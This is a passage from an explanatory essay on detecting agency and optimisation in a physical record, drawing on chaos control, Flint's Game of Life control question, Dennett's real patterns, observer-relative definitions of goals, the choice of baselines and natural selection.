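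The same reviewer also thinks that agency requires learning as well as optimisation. An agent in this sense can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without the learning requirement, bacteria would count as agents because they optimise for infection. So would a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which physicists think might expand through space if one ever formed. The requirement is sensible but hard to check from a single history in which the agent faced only one world.

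### Holding a chaotic system still

The sensitivity of chaotic systems can also help an investigator. Because small differences grow quickly, a chaotic system that stays in one place for a long time needs an explanation. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold such a system on a path it would otherwise leave almost at once.

The *logistic map* is a convenient example. It gives the next value of a quantity *x*, such as an insect population as a fraction of the largest possible one, from the present value:

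next *x* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

At *r* = 3.9, *x* wanders irregularly between about 0.095 and 0.975. There is one value in that range at which it would stay put, and a short calculation shows why it never does:

1. The value repeats itself if *x* = 1 − 1/*r*, which is 0.7436.
2. The slope of the map at that point is 2 − *r*, or −1.9. A small deviation therefore switches sides at every step and grows about 1.9 times.
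3. At that rate, a deviation of one millionth passes 0.01 in 15 steps.

Suppose a record shows *x* staying within 0.01 of this point for 1,000 steps. Unaided, *x* would have had to start within about 2 × 10⁻²⁸¹ of the point (0.01 ÷ 1.9¹⁰⁰⁰). If every starting value between 0 and 1 were equally likely, this would be a result of about 932 bits. Even that start wouldn't be enough in a real system, because there is always some noise, and the noise would grow too. Something must have been correcting *x* in response to where it was, which engineers call *feedback*.

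Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method does this by adjusting *r* very slightly. The controller waits until *x* comes close to 0.7436, then changes *r* at each step by about ten times the current deviation. If *x* is too high by 0.01, for example, *r* goes up from 3.9 to just under 4.0 for one step. The next value is off by 0.0009 instead of 0.019, and the one after that by less than 0.00001. From then on the controller only has to cancel noise. If the noise is about a millionth, the changes in *r* are about a hundred-thousandth, which an investigator might easily overlook.

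The controller can also choose among many targets. At the same value of *r*, there is an equally unstable pattern in which *x* alternates between 0.359 and 0.897, and slightly different instructions would keep *x* in that pattern. So a small part with almost no strength can select what a much larger system does, because the larger system is so sensitive.

By the data-rate theorem in control theory, a deviation that grows by a factor of 1.9 each step when left alone can be kept bounded only by a controller that receives, on average, at least log₂ 1.9, or 0.93, bits of information about *x* per step. An investigator can therefore conclude that something was measuring *x*, even if the record contains no trace of a measuring device.

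This reasoning depends on knowing how the system behaves when left alone. At *r* = 2.9, deviations from the corresponding point shrink by themselves, so 1,000 quiet steps would be ordinary. The investigator could work out the map from a stretch of the record before *x* settled.

Feedback does not require an agent, however. A simple circuit can follow the rule "change *r* by ten times the deviation", and it would leave the same record as a person who made the same adjustments because they wanted *x* to stay at 0.7436, so the likelihood ratio between them would be one. Telling them apart would require evidence that the controller changes its rule when the rule stops serving the goal, which usually means deliberately changing the circumstances.

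### A smiley face in the Game of Life

Flint took the idea of a small part steering a large one to its limit in a 2021 essay, *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*. Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off and all update together. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three neighbours are on. People have built computers out of patterns of these cells. The rules include no agents or actions, so any agent in Life would be an embedded one.

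Flint's *control question* concerns a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. Someone chooses the starting state of a square in one corner, 10²⁰ cells on each side, which is one part in 10²⁰ of the area. The other cells start at random, and the person must choose without seeing them. Is there a choice that will make the whole grid look like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps?

Flint and the essay's readers found that the question needed several adjustments:

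- Some patterns in Life can't arise from any earlier pattern, so the grid only has to come close to the face.
- The corner has 2 to the power 10⁴⁰ possible states and the grid has 2 to the power 10⁶⁰, so most final states are out of reach. The target therefore has to be simple to describe.
- The surroundings might contain a rival. If they held nothing but a copy of the corner pattern, turned upside down in the opposite corner, the grid would stay symmetrical for ever and could never show an upright face. The pattern therefore needs to succeed only in most random surroundings, such as 99 per cent of them.

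Serious rivals would be rare. A particular pattern of *n* cells has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ at any one position, and the grid has about 10⁶⁰ positions, so we should expect any given pattern of up to about 199 cells to appear somewhere in it. A square of about 14 by 14 cells is surely too small to contain anything clever.

A successful corner pattern would meet every condition so far. The outcome would depend on the corner, would stay the same despite differences everywhere else, and would be a different picture if somebody had set the corner differently. Flint counts only patterns that could produce an arbitrary simple shape, which rules out things like an exploding star that also affect a region much larger than themselves. Flint's *AI hypothesis* is that any pattern with this sort of control must achieve it through "perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". If the hypothesis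 is true, finding a small part with this much control would show that something like an agent was there.

Readers raised the strong objection that the small part may need hardly any intelligence to steer the large one. A random grid in Life soon settles into *ash*, a scattering of small still or blinking patterns that is much the same everywhere on a large scale. If a routine can clear ash in one place, it can probably do so all over the grid. A machine could then sweep across by rote, keep track of its position, and leave cells in the right places to form a face. Inventing the routine might take great intelligence, but in that case the determining nexus would be a tool, and the agent would be whoever set up the corner, who doesn't appear in the record.

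Flint answered that matter in our own universe is also spread fairly evenly on the largest scales, yet rearranging the cosmos seems to require something like an AI. The objector replied that at smaller scales our universe contains very different things, from planets to raindrops, and that intelligence is valuable for dealing with this variety, which random Life mostly lacks. Another reader suggested a fairer test of the hypothesis, which was to fill the surroundings with structured patterns that whatever occupies the corner would have to learn about.

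Bacteria and trees are another difficulty for the hypothesis, because they started small and radically reshaped the Earth. Flint accepts this, and sees no difference in kind between them, humans and future AIs in this sort of influence. But that preserves the hypothesis by broadening "AI-like" to cover life in general. A bacterium doesn't obviously select its actions for their expected effect, so an investigator who relied on the hypothesis might mistake life for an agent.

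When Flint wrote, nobody had built a working corner pattern, and the main obstacle was the ash. One enthusiast had fired gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally, into a field of ash along twenty neighbouring lanes, hoping to cut a path. The collisions made more debris than they removed, and a spike of ash grew back towards the source. Better clearing methods appeared later in 2021. About a year after the essay, Dave Greene, who co-wrote a book on Life, thought a very slow face-builder might well succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, although the clearing methods weren't yet fully proven.

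Construction in empty space is more advanced. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes a design, completed in November 2022, in which 15 gliders can construct any pattern that can be built in Life, without leaving debris. Each glider has five live cells, so 75 live cells are enough. The distances between the gliders encode the instructions, and on an unlimited grid those distances can be as long as necessary. But the rest of the grid has to be empty, because one stray live cell in the wrong place could ruin the construction. The gliders therefore belong in the same table entry as the gust of wind.

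### What a world's laws allow

Life is unusually easy to tidy up because its rules can destroy information. A single live cell in an empty area dies at the next step and leaves no trace. By contrast, the microscopic laws of physics, as physicists usually understand them, are *reversible*, meaning that two different states never turn into the same one.

In a reversible world of the same size, the answer to Flint's control question would be no. Once someone has set the corner, each possible arrangement of the surroundings must lead to a different final state. There are 2 to the power (10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) arrangements, and far fewer final states match the face in even 51 per cent of their cells. So for nearly every arrangement, the final grid would match the face hardly better than random cells do.

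A small part can therefore steer a large reversible world only if the world starts out fairly orderly, and the part has to leave disorder somewhere else. The person who set Yudkowsky's world-saving switch left it in a photon of waste heat. This supports the replier's emphasis on negentropy. In a physical record, the place to look for a determining nexus is where something controls a supply of usable energy.

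A related question is whether a world's laws allow complete control over a region whose contents are unknown. In 2010, Dominik Janzing asked whether any cellular automaton is *physically universal*. An automaton is physically universal if, for any finite region and any operation on its contents, some arrangement of the surroundings makes the automaton's rules carry out that operation, whatever the contents are. Life is not physically universal. A region with a lone cell and an empty region become identical after one step, so no surroundings could turn the lone cell into a block while leaving the empty region empty.

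Luke Schaeffer answered Janzing's question in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015) by constructing a two-dimensional example, and Ville Salo and Ilkka Törmä later found a one-dimensional one. In Schaeffer's automaton, the region's contents break up into particles that fly outwards. Machinery in the surroundings catches them, computes the result of the operation, and sends particles back to assemble it.

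This counts against the idea that controlling something unknown takes thought, because the machinery is a fixed circuit that follows the same plan every time. But the machinery is much larger than the region it controls. Flint asked about a small pattern controlling a large area, and Schaeffer's result leaves open whether a fixed circuit could do that too.

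## A fifth view: agency depends on the observer

Schaeffer's machinery is a fixed circuit, but someone could also describe it as trying to put part of the grid into a chosen state. On the earlier views, at most one of these two descriptions is right, and the task is to find evidence that shows which. On the fifth view, both can be right. Some observers find it useful to describe some of the patterns in a record in terms of goals, but there is no further fact about whether an agent was at work.

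### Useful descriptions and real patterns

Dennett justifies the intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent, by the predictions it makes possible. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reprints a passage in which he answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, and so predict share prices days ahead without treating anybody there as having beliefs. Whether people have beliefs would then seem to depend on the observer, and only observers with our limitations would say they do.

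Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss something "perfectly objective". When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, the Martians predict every movement of his fingers. But countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians don't see what all of these have in common. Dennett then imagines a prediction contest in which a human and a Martian overhear a telephone call and learn that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after calculating what will happen at every junction on the way, and can't understand how the human did it.

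Anyone with a complete record of a deterministic world is in much the same position as the Martians. The starting state and the laws determine everything that follows, so an accurate description of the record need not mention an agent.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a frame of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some dots wrong at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of the errors takes about 73 bits. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 730, which saves around 170 bits, minus those needed to describe the bars. If half are wrong, there is no saving and so, by this test, no pattern, even though the same program drew the frame.

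Dennett's example of an agent's pattern is a chess-playing computer built in the Game of Life, where the computer might cover 10¹³ cells. An observer can see every cell and use the rule to predict what each will do. But an observer who knows that the cells form a chess player can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Without the idea of chess, the observer would probably miss the pattern and see only dots.

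Nothing in Dennett's test so far depends on the observer, but a difficulty arises when more than one pattern fits. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella, and bet on what she will do. Suppose they each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no bets. They agree on 800 and win 700 of those. They disagree on the other 200, and each wins 100. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, which saves about 278 of the 1,000 bits needed to record the outcomes, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test. Pooling their predictions would save about 365 bits, but wouldn't help with the 200 bets on which they disagree. Dennett says that if there is never a pattern in who wins those 200, no deeper fact makes one account of Ella's beliefs the true one.

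The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett's claim is more radical, because his rival interpretations can lead to different predictions, while the two temperature scales never do. But he doesn't conclude that any interpretation will do, and points out that people have got rich by selling astrology but never by betting on its predictions.

### Actions and goals as they appear to an observer

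Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, made the observer part of the definition. They asked when a single series of incomplete observations would look like an agent's work to a passive observer with some memory. In a deterministic universe everything follows from what came before, which is hard to square with the idea that agents make things happen. Biehl and Polani therefore define how actions and goals appear, and set aside what causes the appearance.

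At each step *t*, the observer receives an observation *s*ₜ and has a memory state *m*ₜ. There are two definitions:

- *Apparent action*: at two different times the observer has the same observation and the same memory, but what comes next is different. The observer suspects a hidden mechanism and interprets it as an action. The amount of apparent action is H(S′ | S, M), the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next observation given the present observation and memory.
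- *Apparent goal-directedness*: the length of the whole sequence in bits, minus its length after a program such as gzip has compressed it. The idea is that pursuing a goal leaves some pattern, and any pattern makes the sequence more compressible.

Suppose someone watches a lamp in a distant hut for 13 nights and writes 1 when it is lit:

0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0

An observer with no memory sees apparent actions. Of the first 12 nights, eight are dark. Four of those come before another dark night and four before a lit one, so each dark night leaves one bit of uncertainty about the next night. The four lit nights all come before a dark one, so they leave none. The average is 8/12, or 0.67 bits a night. An observer who remembers the previous night sees no apparent actions, because a lit night always follows two dark ones and a dark night always follows any other pair.

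The sequence is too short for gzip to be useful, because gzip adds 144 bits to every file. But if the lamp continues this way for 3,000 nights and the record compresses to 200 bits, the apparent goal-directedness is 2,800 bits for both observers.

Biehl and Polani count something as an agent only if it has both appearances. The forgetful observer therefore sees an agent in the hut and the other observer doesn't, although they have watched the same lamp. The lamp might be on a timer, or somebody might light it every third night.

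Three examples show how the definitions work together. A speck of dust jostled by molecules shows a lot of apparent action but hardly any pattern. A thrown ball follows a regular path, but it shows no apparent action because an observer who remembers its last position can predict the next one. A thief guessing the combination of a safe shows both apparent action and pattern, because the thief starts from the same position each time and never tries a combination twice. The absence of repeats is hard to detect at first. If the thief picks at random from 10,000 combinations, it shortens the description of the attempts by less than one bit after 100 attempts, and by about 14,400 bits after all 10,000. An observer who relied on gzip would miss this pattern, because gzip compresses by finding repetition.

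By these definitions, a better memory can remove apparent actions and never increases the observer's average uncertainty. An observer who could see and remember everything in a deterministic world would find no apparent actions, and so no agents. This supports the fifth view, but it also shows how little the definition of action requires, because many of the forgetful observer's agents are things that the observer failed to predict.

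### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and they argue this separately for behaviour and for internal states.

The behavioural half concerns measures of how well a system's actions fit the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given goal. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random fits that goal as well as any other mouse would. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, its actions perfectly fit the goal of reaching a black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard think technical fixes could handle such cases.

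They find it harder to say how specific the description of a goal should be. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it or to keep it from other mice. They also consider adding a second mouse. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

Some of these difficulties don't count against there being a goal. In a maze with only one piece of cheese, the goals "this piece of cheese" and "any piece of cheese" predict the same run, so we can't tell them apart from the record. But both predict the run far better than random wandering does. A calculation that is too large to finish can still have an answer, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

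The second half of the argument is that looking inside a system may not reveal its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may find cheese while representing only "something yellow". Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) which task the network had learned. The program did no better than chance.

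However, anyone could presumably identify each network's task by running it on examples of both tasks. The experiment therefore seems better evidence that raw weights are hard to read than that they contain no information about a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice, provided people state the assumptions behind them.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion more generally. They take four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that each depends on a choice:

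- *A boundary.* When a person feels their way with a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- *Being the source of one's actions.* The answer depends on which variables the observer puts in a causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge of their own method.
- *A goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the room to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. The observer needs some principle for dismissing such goals.
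- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a *reference frame*. They argue philosophically, without a formal proof. The most important gap is that they leave open which frames are reasonable. Agency could depend on the frame and still be the same in every reasonable one.

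### How much the observer can change

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence turns agency into a property of a perspective. They propose that a system is an agent only if its own activity changes the rule by which it processes information, and they regard this condition as a property of the system itself. Memory with a fixed rule is not enough. But an observer can redescribe a changing rule as a fixed rule with a larger memory, by counting whatever changes as part of the memory. Their condition therefore seems to need a reference frame too.

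A better reply accepts that agency is relative to an interpretation the observer chooses, but holds that the system determines whether that interpretation fits. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, yet if a driver and a police officer both measure it against the road, one of them can be wrong. Similarly, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) describes how an observer could in principle check whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with a particular set of beliefs and a particular goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, developed a mathematical framework for such interpretations that also covers some agents with limited powers of thought.

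If observers differ only in the language they use to measure simplicity, there is a limit to how far they can disagree. A program written in one language will run in another once somebody adds a translator. If the translators between two languages are at most *c* bits long, then for every *x*

|K₁(*x*) − K₂(*x*)| ≤ *c*

Suppose each observer gives a hypothesis of description length K a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ. Changing the description language alters the lengths of the agent hypothesis and its rival by at most *c* bits each, so it changes the odds between them by a factor of at most 2²ᶜ.

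*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes a remark by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov that reasonable languages might differ by hundreds of bits, but not tens of thousands. If *c* is 200, two observers can differ by up to 400 bits.

In the tray example, each red object chosen adds 2 bits in favour of "always takes the red one" over random choice. After 50 trays the evidence totals 100 bits, and the choice of language could still reverse the conclusion. After 5,000 trays it totals 10,000 bits. If one observer subtracts 20 bits for the length of the goal, the other subtracts at most 420, and both are overwhelmingly confident that the choices weren't random.

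This limit is a worst case, and two languages that both have a short way to say "repeat" will differ by much less over a run of heads. But the limit does not protect against a language invented to suit the record, because *c* can then be enormous. The remedy in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is to allow only languages that a short program can translate into an agreed reference language, but there is no agreement yet on which language that should be.

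Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains that observers who use ideal simplicity priors will almost certainly come to agree in their predictions as the record grows. But no computer can calculate those priors, and computable approximations don't guarantee agreement. For any such approximation, someone can construct an orderly sequence by checking at each step which digit the approximation gives the higher probability and writing down the other. An observer who relies on the approximation will never do better than guessing on that sequence, while one who suspects how it was made can predict every digit, so the two may never agree, however long the record is.

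Even observers who agree on every prediction may attribute different goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. They split this behaviour into a goal and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a goal into actions. At least three splits fit perfectly:

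- The person has no goal, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person's goal is to do exactly what they do, and the planner pursues it.
- The person's goal is to avoid doing what they do, and the planner always chooses the worst action for that goal.

Each of these three splits takes only slightly longer to describe than the behaviour itself. Any split that fits the behaviour also determines it, so no such split can be much shorter than these three, and a preference for simplicity doesn't rule any of them out. Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible account also leaves its length about the same.

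This is the strongest argument for the fifth view, because observing more behaviour can't refute it. It is a serious problem for an AI that has to work out what somebody wants and then provide it, but less serious for someone who only wants to know whether anything was steering events. If the shortest description of the behaviour at the trays is "find the red object and take it", the planner without a goal has to contain that same procedure. An observer who refuses to call this an agent must still account for something that finds the red object in whichever of the four positions it is in.

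## What would have happened without an agent

Picking the red object from fifty trays in a row is remarkable only because it would hardly ever happen without something that looks for red. Most of the views so far depend on a similar judgement about how likely a result would be without an agent. In the thread that Shmi started, the reader who suggested searching for improbable results immediately worried that the reasoning was circular. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a similar difficulty, that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a measure of optimisation has to start from how likely a taco was in each place. The commenter thought that working out this default distribution is "the entire problem".

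The objection goes like this:

1. An outcome is a sign of an agent if it would have been improbable without one.
2. To judge that, the investigator has to know how the world behaves when no agent is acting.
3. To learn this from past events, the investigator has to pick out the events in which no agent acted.
4. Picking them out requires a way to detect agents, which is what the investigator was trying to find.

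*Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) gives a version that starts from Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. The obvious baseline is a driver who turns at random. If there are 12 junctions with three ways out of each, and only one route works, a random driver has a 1 in 531,441 chance of arriving, so arriving scores 19 bits.

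But the 19 bits depend on assuming that Yudkowsky's friend turns at random, which Yudkowsky doesn't believe. To calculate them, he has to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport, while remembering everything else about the car and the streets. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would contain an agency detector, because one has to identify the agent before one can forget it. He therefore sees optimisation power as a way to check agents that somebody has already located, not to locate them.

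### How much harm the circle does

The third step of the objection is the weakest. An investigator can often calculate a baseline from physical laws instead of collecting one from past cases. For example, the laws of mechanics are enough to work out how a pendulum would swing without an agent's interference.

Even when the investigator does have to collect cases, a few hidden agents among them do only one kind of harm. Suppose a fraction *c* of the supposedly agentless cases had an agent in them. Let P be the true probability of a result at least this good without an agent, and Q its probability with one. The investigator will then measure

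measured baseline = (1 − *c*) × P + *c* × Q

This is at least (1 − *c*) × P, so the score can be too high by at most −log₂(1 − *c*) bits. Even if half the cases had hidden agents, the score would be at most one bit too high.

However, the score can be much too low. If one beach in a hundred has a hidden child who always sorts the pebbles, the investigator will measure a baseline of about 1 in 100 for a sorted row. The row then scores 6.6 bits instead of 15.3. Hidden agents in the baseline therefore make an investigator overlook other agents, but they hardly ever cause a false alarm.

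So the circularity isn't a serious problem as long as agents are fairly rare. Doctors face a similar circularity when they set the normal range for a blood test using people who seem healthy, some of whom are ill. If agents are everywhere, the method fails because their effects will look normal. The inequality also doesn't protect against comparison cases that differ from the record in some ordinary physical way.

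### Sixty-four spins

The choice of baseline can matter far more than the presence of a hidden agent. Suppose an investigator finds an eight-by-eight grid of atoms, each acting as a tiny magnet, or *spin*, that can point up or down. All 64 spins point up, and the investigator ranks arrangements by how many point up.

The simplest baseline is to count every arrangement equally. Only one of the 2⁶⁴ arrangements is as good as the one recorded, so the record scores 64 bits. This is reasonable if nothing favours one arrangement over another, but it is often unclear what to count.

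RNA, a chain molecule that folds up on itself, is an example. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (Dingle and Hutter, 2026) says that a chain of L letters has 4ᴸ possible sequences but only around 1.76ᴸ possible folding patterns. For 30 letters, that is about 10¹⁸ sequences and 23 million patterns. If every pattern is equally likely, the one with no bonds has a probability of about 1 in 23 million, or 24 bits. If every sequence is equally likely instead, that pattern is the most probable result, because more sequences adopt it than any other.

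Running the known laws from typical starting states gives another baseline. In many magnets, neighbouring spins tend to line up. The standard description, the Ising model, gives each pair of neighbours an energy of −J if they line up and +J if they don't. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement with total energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant.

If the edges of the grid wrap round, every spin has four neighbours, and flipping one spin in an aligned grid takes 8J of energy. At kT = J, a low temperature for this magnet, each arrangement with one flipped spin is about 2,981 times less probable than perfect alignment, and all 64 such arrangements together are only 2 per cent as probable. When these and rarer arrangements are included, the grid points entirely up 48.9 per cent of the time and entirely down just as often, so the record that scored 64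 bits now scores 1.03.

| How the magnet behaves | Score of 64 spins pointing up |
|---|---|
| Spins ignore one another | 64 bits |
| Neighbours tend to align, kT = 10J | 46 bits |
| Neighbours tend to align, kT = J | 1.03 bits |
| Half the links favour alignment and half oppose it, at any temperature | At least 64 bits |

The last row describes a *spin glass*, a material with conflicting links. Perfect alignment satisfies only half of the links, so it is no more likely than the average arrangement, and it becomes less likely as the material cools. An investigator who found a spin glass fully aligned would have good reason to look for an outside cause. The laws of magnetism alone would explain the same alignment of 64 spins in a cold ordinary magnet.

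Running the laws works well here because the dynamics are known and 64 spins are too few to contain an agent. On a larger scale, this method has two difficulties. The first is deciding what counts as a typical starting state. Given the exact starting state of a deterministic world, the laws make the actual outcome certain, whether or not there was an agent. The investigator therefore has to start from a less precise description, and different descriptions give different scores.

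The other difficulty is that the laws also produce agents. If somebody could simulate the early Earth many times, some runs would presumably lead to people who build cars. If this happened in one run in a million, a Toyota Corolla would score about 20 bits, however few arrangements of its atoms make a working car. To remove those runs, the investigator would have to recognise the agents in them.

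### Quiet places and missing drivers

An investigator who can't run the laws may be able to observe places without agents. For the row of pebbles, these might be beaches on uninhabited islands. The investigator has to assume that the islands really are uninhabited, and that their stones and waves resemble those on the original beach. The second assumption can easily fail, since people may have avoided an island because its coast is rough.

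The number of beaches also limits the score. If 1,000 beaches have no sorted rows, the investigator can be 95 per cent confident only that the probability of one is below about 3 in 1,000, which supports a score of 8.4 bits. Supporting the full 15.3 bits would take about 121,000 beaches.

Several similar cases may also have a single cause. Twenty cold magnets that all point up score about 20 bits if each settled independently. But magnetic minerals in a lava flow line up with the Earth's field as they cool, so thousands of grains can point the same way without an agent.

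A different approach is to remove the suspected agent and run events again, but the score then depends on what replaces the agent. On the drive to the airport, if there is no driver, the car never leaves the kerb, so its arrival gets an infinite score. With a random driver, arriving scores 19 bits, and with a taxi driver in the friend's place, it scores almost nothing.

Researchers who try to stop AI systems from causing unnecessary side effects have also had to choose a baseline. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews two of them. The *initial state* baseline compares the present with the world as it was when the agent started. Someone who used it to study a garden's history would wrongly attribute seasonal changes to the gardener. The *initial inaction* baseline compares the present with how the world would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.

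Doing nothing can mean that the agent was never switched on, or that it was switched on and gave an empty output. These can have different results, since a watchman asleep at the gate may still deter thieves who would enter if the gate were empty. Some baselines deliberately include an agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for a system that can hand any decision to a human, where the baseline is how well things would go if it always did so. This is a sensible baseline for judging what the system adds, but it wouldn't help determine whether any agent was present.

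An investigator could do without Demski's agency detector by removing every small part of the world in turn. But this would pick out anything the outcome depended on, including things that aren't agents. *Defining optimization* gives the example of a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water could end up almost anywhere. The cap makes it nearly certain that the water stays inside, an otherwise improbable result, yet hardly anyone would call the cap an optimiser.

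### Why simple results are common

Equal counting gives 64 spins pointing up the same probability as any other arrangement. *Algorithmic probability* is higher for simpler results. It is the probability that a computer will print a given string if each bit of its program is set by a coin toss, and it is roughly 2^(−K(*x*)) for a string of description length K(*x*). If a program for "64 ups" takes 10 bits, the record has an improbability of about 10 bits, compared with 64 under equal counting.

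The assumption is that the past resembled a randomly chosen program. This seems far-fetched, but Dingle and Hutter give a reason to expect simple results at the extremes. Anyone can identify an item by describing the set it belongs to, the rule that ranks the set, and the item's place in the ranking. So

K(item) ≤ K(set) + K(rule) + K(rank) + a constant

Everything here takes the size of the problem as given. The best item has rank 1, which takes almost no space to state, so if the set and the rule are simple, the best item must be simple too. The same is true of the worst item.

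So one object will often be the best by several standards. Suppose two rules rank all 64-bit strings. If the rankings are random and unrelated, the same string comes top in both with probability 1 in 2⁶⁴. If both rules are simple, both winners must come from the small group of simple strings. With 1,000 strings in that group, all equally likely to win, the probability of a shared winner is 1 in 1,000.

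Dingle and Hutter mention model proteins in which a few regular shapes fold fastest, withstand heat best and tolerate mutations well. Such successes should not be counted as separate evidence of design. In the example with 64-bit strings, a second success adds about 10 bits, compared with 64 for the first.

Their argument is about what to expect beforehand, and it doesn't give the size of the simple group. Two simple rules can also disagree completely, for example when one ranks strings in the reverse order of the other. *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems* (2025) points out that outliers in a simple set must have low complexity, but items of low complexity need not be outliers.

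A complicated rule can also have a simple best solution. Dingle and Hutter consider a magnet whose links all favour alignment but have many different strengths. Listing the strengths takes a long description, yet the best arrangement is still for every spin to point the same way. So perfect alignment doesn't require anyone to have tuned the links.

Algorithmic probability is a poor baseline in practice because no program can calculate it in general. Bauwens and colleagues suggest that large language models might now approximate it. But these models learn mostly from human writing, so they give a sonnet a far higher probability than a jumble of letters because poets have written sonnets. Algorithmic probability itself has a similar flaw, since a short program could simulate a whole world with agents in it.

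### Natural selection

Natural selection is the most important alternative explanation to an agent, because it produces eyes and wings, which look as much like solutions to problems as anything people have built. It does this through many small steps, so the probability of a result can't be calculated as if it were a single random draw. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the creationist calculation that treats a working protein this way to saying that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long.

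The same number of possibilities as in the magnet shows how selection avoids the long step. Suppose an organism has 64 genes, each with a good and a bad version. A single random draw gets all 64 right once in about 18 billion billion tries. Selection works differently:

1. Start with random versions, of which about 32 will be good.
2. Change one gene at random.
3. Keep the change if it is an improvement, and otherwise undo it.
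4. Repeat.

When *k* genes are still bad, the next change fixes one of them with probability *k*/64, so the next improvement takes 64/*k* changes on average. Adding these up from *k* = 32 down to *k* = 1 gives

64 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/32) ≈ 260 changes

Real selection is more wasteful, because useful mutations often die out by chance. In a large population, a new mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to everyone. If that applied to every improvement here, selection would need 50 times as many changes, or about 13,000, which is still far fewer than 18 billion billion.

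The shortcut works only if partial success helps the organism. If the organism benefits only when all 64 genes are good, selection has no partial progress to keep, and the search is no faster than drawing all 64 at random. Suppose instead that the genes form eight groups of eight, and that each group helps once it is complete. Redrawing one group until it is right takes 256 tries on average, so all eight take about 2,000. The search time therefore depends much more on the largest step that selection can't break into smaller ones than on the total number of possibilities.

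The light-sensitive proteins in the human eye are a real example of change by small steps. Gyges notes that the proteins for red and green are about 96 per cent similar. Each is a chain of 364 amino acids of 20 kinds, so finding one exact chain from scratch would take 1,573 bits. The two chains differ in about 15 places. Making all 15 changes to the red protein at once would take about 150 bits, while any single change takes about 13. If the proteins in between also work, selection can make the changes one at a time, at about 13 bits each.

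In the example with 64 genes, somebody decided in advance which versions were good. In nature, a version is good if it tends to leave more descendants in the current surroundings, so which versions are good changes as the surroundings do. Gyges describes a population as improving unsteadily while its surroundings keep changing.

Selection is optimisation without an agent, because it favours reproductive success but doesn't choose anything for its expected effect. One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes a similar distinction. Suppose five outcomes run from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent may have to choose between a gamble that gives B or D and another that gives A or E, and so has to decide how much better E is than D. In selection, mutations occur and some of their carriers die, without any such comparison.

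Another participant objected that some definitions of an agent would include processes like selection. Kenton and colleagues, for example, would count a mouse as an agent because it would run a different way if the cheese were usually somewhere else, and selection likewise produces different animals in a different climate. But selection does this only after many animals have lived and died in that climate, whereas a mouse that knows where the cheese is can turn the right way on its first attempt. This difference is a good reason not to count selection as an agent.

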